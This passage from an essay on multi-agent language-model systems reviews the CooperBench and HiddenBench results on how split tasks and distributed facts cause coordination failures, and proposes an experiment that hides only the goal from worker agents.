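The main study also used models from 2025 or earlier, the most capable being GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers later tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on web browsing. Their formula had correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held out from the original data. For all three newer models, it predicted the mixture of orchestrator and debate, which wasn't the best for any of them. The best arrangement improved on a single agent by 7% with GPT-5.2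 and by about 40% with the Gemini models.

Coupling is still a sensible guide for builders, and it fits what Anthropic and Cognition learned from their own products. To test how well it predicts results, someone would need to rate each task's coupling before any team attempts it.

### Two programmers with half the request each

In the Google study every agent had the whole task. *CooperBench*, whose main result supported Yan's doubts about agents that negotiate, splits each task between two agents. It has 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent is asked to add one new feature and cannot see the other's request. Both features change the same part of the program, and in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict unless they are adapted. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. A program then merges the two versions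 and tests both features.

The pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent given both requests. But that comparison changes three things at once, because the single agent has the whole goal, all the task context and nobody to coordinate with. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers switched off the pairs' messages, which were the agents' only source of task context about each other, and success rates hardly changed.

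Agents that could message each other made fewer conflicting edits, and sending a plan in the first message nearly halved the rate of conflicts, from 51.5% to 29.4%. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the features work together. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their functions should use.

Agents also often ignored information they had. One agent learned from its partner exactly where some new code would go, then worked as if that code would never exist. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to this kind of mistake, 32% to agents breaking promises, and 26% to poor communication. If this pattern is general, adding task context to a brief will help less than a builder hopes, because the worker also has to draw the right conclusion from it.

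On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average. An orchestrator could prevent many such failures by reading both requests and deciding the shared values in advance, though *CooperBench* doesn't test this. Cursor dealt with split-brain design in roughly this way.

### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Workers also have to pass information to whoever decides. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built the HiddenBench benchmark to test this. It uses *hidden profiles*, a method social psychologists developed in the 1980s, in which group members can find the best option only if they pool what each of them knows.

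In one task, four agents must choose where to take people in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, though there is also a driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

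Each agent also has one fact of its own: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a massive fire is blocking that truck. Each fact means little alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. No agent is told that the others have different information.

HiddenBench varies task context and holds goal understanding fixed, since every agent knows which decision the group has to make. Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

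The size of the gap depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 57 that agents nearly always solved with all the facts and nearly always got wrong with only their own. The tasks were also designed so that the shared facts point to a wrong answer. The 30.1% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often ordinary teams fail.

The attempted fixes are more useful because they show where the information gets lost. Li and colleagues tried them on 18 tasks.

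| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection, for two rounds | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents nearly always reasoned correctly once they had shared the facts. They failed because they agreed on the obvious option before anyone had mentioned the river or the dam. Asking them to share everything worked much less well than forcing them to. In a separate test on three tasks, that request raised GPT-4.1's score to 46.7%. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three agents, but by less than one point in groups of seven. *Consilience* (2026) starts from this result and treats the timing and content of messages as something for a system to control.

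The last procedure in HiddenBench resembles a system in which every worker sends a complete handoff to one agent, although HiddenBench has no orchestrator. The risk in such a system is a handoff that is too short. A worker that learns the river level is just below the bridge may leave this out because the bridge is still open and the worker has heard nothing about a dam. The remedy supports the weak claim because it needed only a rule about what to report, which workers could follow without understanding the whole situation.

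### Hiding only the goal

None of these experiments removes only the workers' understanding of the goal, and no other published experiment from 2026 appears to either. The closest is probably still ChatDev's test without role descriptions, which removed instructions about what a good program looks like. The workers in Piriyakulkij and colleagues' study don't see the user's request, but they don't see the job's history either.

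The missing experiment would be easy to run in Ruan and colleagues' system by deleting the original question from the workers' prompt and keeping the instruction and the selected context. This would probably make little difference on many GAIA tasks. A worker can check whether a jade snake's hands are visible without being told about the exhibition. But the orchestrator also raised the possibility that the monkey, the dog and the pig might have paws rather than hands, and a worker deciding whether a paw counts would do better with the exact wording of the question.

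A more informative version would use jobs whose purpose changes what counts as a good result. In the conference example, every programme worker would receive all the bookings and speakers' replies, but only half would be told that the event exists to bring engineers and city officials together. The experimenter would then count the sessions that mix the two groups. The purpose would have to be impossible to guess from the bookings, because a capable model that guessed it would know as much as the workers who were told.
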